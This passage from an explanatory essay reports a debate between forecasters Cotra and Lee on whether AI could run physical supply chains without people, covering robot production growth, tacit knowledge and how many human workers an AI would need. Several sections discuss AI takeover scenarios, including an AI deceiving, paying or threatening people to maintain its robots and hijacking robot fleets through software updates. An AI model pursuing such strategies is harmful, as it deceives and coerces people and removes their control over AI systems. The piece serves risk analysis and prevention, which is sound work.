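Robots that help build robots could make production grow faster and faster, which some forecasters call an *industrial explosion*. Cotra asked Lee if, once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough, one could extrapolate from production that doubled every year. Lee replied that manufacturing becomes predictable at that stage, because costs fall by a similar proportion with each doubling.

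If production started at 10,000 humanoids a year and doubled annually, factories would have built about 1.3 million in total after seven years, 10 million after ten and more than a billion after 17. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of a reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which this growth would supply within her ten years. Lee talks about 100 million or a billion, which would take 14 to 17 years. That falls within his own estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to that many robots, so the rest of his 50 years must come mostly from waiting for the prototype.

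These totals include robots that have broken down. If production doubles every year and nobody repairs anything, the share of all the robots ever built that still work settles at

share working = g / (g + d),

where g is the growth rate, 0.69 a year for annual doubling, and d is one divided by a robot's average life in years. A fleet of any given size then arrives later than it would if the robots lasted for ever:

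| Average life without repair | Share still working | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.3% | About 6 years |
| 6 months | 26% | 2 years |
| 2 years | 58% | 9 months |
| 5 years | 78% | 4 months |

Poor durability causes a surprisingly short delay, because a fast-growing fleet consists mostly of new robots. Even if robots lasted just a week, the schedule would slip by only about six years. But this calculation assumes that production keeps doubling. Lee objects that it wouldn't, because nobody will want to buy a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week.

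An AI that ran its own economy could ignore profit, but it would still need an elbow motor for every robot, and robots that lasted only a week would use up a great many. Its supplies of magnets, gearboxes and chips would also have to double every year, and none of the industries that make them has grown that fast for long.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a certain machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Such *tacit knowledge* comes from practice, and the people who have it may never have put it into words. AI Impacts makes a similar argument and adds that other organisations have found this expertise hard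 to copy.

Cotra replied that companies can train AI systems on exactly these tasks with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trial and error, and that they have a financial reason to do so. She added that more capable systems may also be able to learn an unfamiliar job much as a clever newcomer would, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting.

The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC recovered after its American service engineers left, which suggests that a plant can replace some missing expertise in three or four years. This is only a partial test, and very different from Lee's thought experiment, because YMTC still had experienced staff of its own.

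They also disagreed about how much money there is in automating a chip plant. Lee suspects that the routine work is already automated, and that the remaining people are there because machines sometimes need fixing, including at night. Replacing them would save their wages without making the plant much faster. Cotra answered that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can't expand quickly enough to meet demand for AI chips. Collier added that American efforts to build new plants keep running short of trained workers. Lee agreed that being able to build more plants would be very profitable.

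Collier pointed out that chips are only one product in a long chain. People also have to mine and transport the ores, and automating many of those industries would earn much less money. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers once wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at roughly the same time. She expects physical work to go the same way, with robots acquiring the unprofitable skills along with the profitable ones. This expectation rests on an analogy with language models and has not yet been demonstrated in robots.

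### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a typical job and hire a person for the rest. A simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as someone puts a box of parts next to it. The remaining work can also be hard to automate. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

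The jobs that remain are also scattered. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, someone has to be at that mine. Suppose 100,000 such sites each need one person within reach at all times. At 40 hours a week each, that takes 420,000 people, even if each has only a few minutes of work a day.

An AI could reduce that number with humanoids. A mining company that can hire a local worker has no reason to buy a slow, expensive robot that is idle most of the day, but an AI with no workers to hire would judge the cost differently. Lee's argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why companies may keep people in these jobs for a long time than as proof that robots couldn't do them.

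Lee's economic argument still applies under Cotra's definition, though, because self-sufficiency depends on the robots that are in place on the day people disappear. If it is cheaper to employ people until then, nobody will have put humanoid robots to work in the mines.

Cotra also leaves open a route that needs few ordinary robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Lee doesn't dismiss this, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Neither forecaster has a record of failures or repairs from which to estimate when such machines might work, so their forecasts differ here mostly because Cotra expects more from very intelligent AI.

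### Taking over with people still at work

An AI would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but not to rule over people. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that wants to rule a world without people needs robots that work independently of them, whereas one that enslaves people needs no robots. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work.

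An AI could pay people to maintain and supply its robots, deceive them about the purpose of the work or threaten them. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a much more capable system tricking someone into doing something terrible. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that such laboratory work has many delicate steps and would more likely fail. Even people who are willing to help an AI may therefore not succeed at the task.

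AI Impacts objects that an AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, all over the world, and that this is much harder than persuading a small, chosen group. But most of these people wouldn't need persuading. Grid operators who keep the power on for homes and hospitals also keep it on for data centres, and they would go on doing this under almost any government. To cut off the AI, they would have to know which buildings to disconnect and still control the switches, or else be prepared to black out their own cities.

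The participant who raised the power problem in the salvage debate held a similar view. Asked why an AI couldn't do what Joseph Stalin did, they said that Stalin rose slowly, through alliances and an existing position of power, and never had to create an economy from nothing. They thought a successful AI takeover would probably happen the same way. On this view, dependence on people makes a takeover slower and gives others more time to notice it.

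Lee can imagine an AI that makes all of a society's important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, but he doubts that people would put up with it. His scepticism about robots doesn't rule out this kind of takeover, and it implies that the AI would have a reason to keep many people alive for a long time.

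People can also come to depend on robots for repairs. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a hostile state or a rogue AI might seize control of millions of robots through a single software update. If robots had by then taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people left to restore damaged infrastructure. By the estimates in the last section, most hijacked robots would stop within days without human help, but they could do enormous damage in that time. Among other measures, the paper recommends favouring specialised robots over general-purpose ones. This would also preserve more of the odd jobs that only people can do.

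### Counting the people an AI needs

If people can be made to help, it matters how many of them an AI needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute this. Cotra wants researchers to work out the number properly and track it over time, because the danger changes as the number falls. An AI that needs a million people has to control something like a country, while one that needs only hundreds or a few thousand could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

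Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people robot fleets could depend on. Cotra asked whether thousands might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. Lee said no, and thought the number could be in the millions or even the hundreds of millions. If the present number is 20 million, automating 99% of their work would still leave 200,000 people. Reducing the number to a thousand would require automating 99.995% of the work.

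Cotra has in mind a map of the AI supply chain that would show what people and robots each do at every stage, from power stations to TSMC's plants, but nobody has produced one yet. Counting employees would be a start, though the count would include some people whose jobs an AI wouldn't need done. It would also miss the people who provide the essential workers with food, housing and medicine, and who are therefore essential too.

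A single total also doesn't show that some workers are much harder to replace than others. New York isolated 31 grid operators in 2020 because it couldn't have replaced them quickly. Losing a few hundred such specialists might therefore stop an AI that still had millions of other people working for it. For preventing a takeover, the number of these specialists matters as much as Cotra's total.

Vermeer has called predictions of extinction through AI "prophecies" because they all rely on crucial assumptions that nobody can test, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Cotra's number is easier to check than most of what the two sides dispute. An inspector can count the people on a night shift at a chip plant and count again a year later. If the number of workers kept falling towards zero across the whole supply chain, Lee would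 have to revise his forecast, and if it levelled off at the last few per cent, Cotra would.

The number of people still doing this work will be hardest to interpret when it matters most. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the physical work, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. The only direct test would be to have them stop working and see how long everything keeps running.
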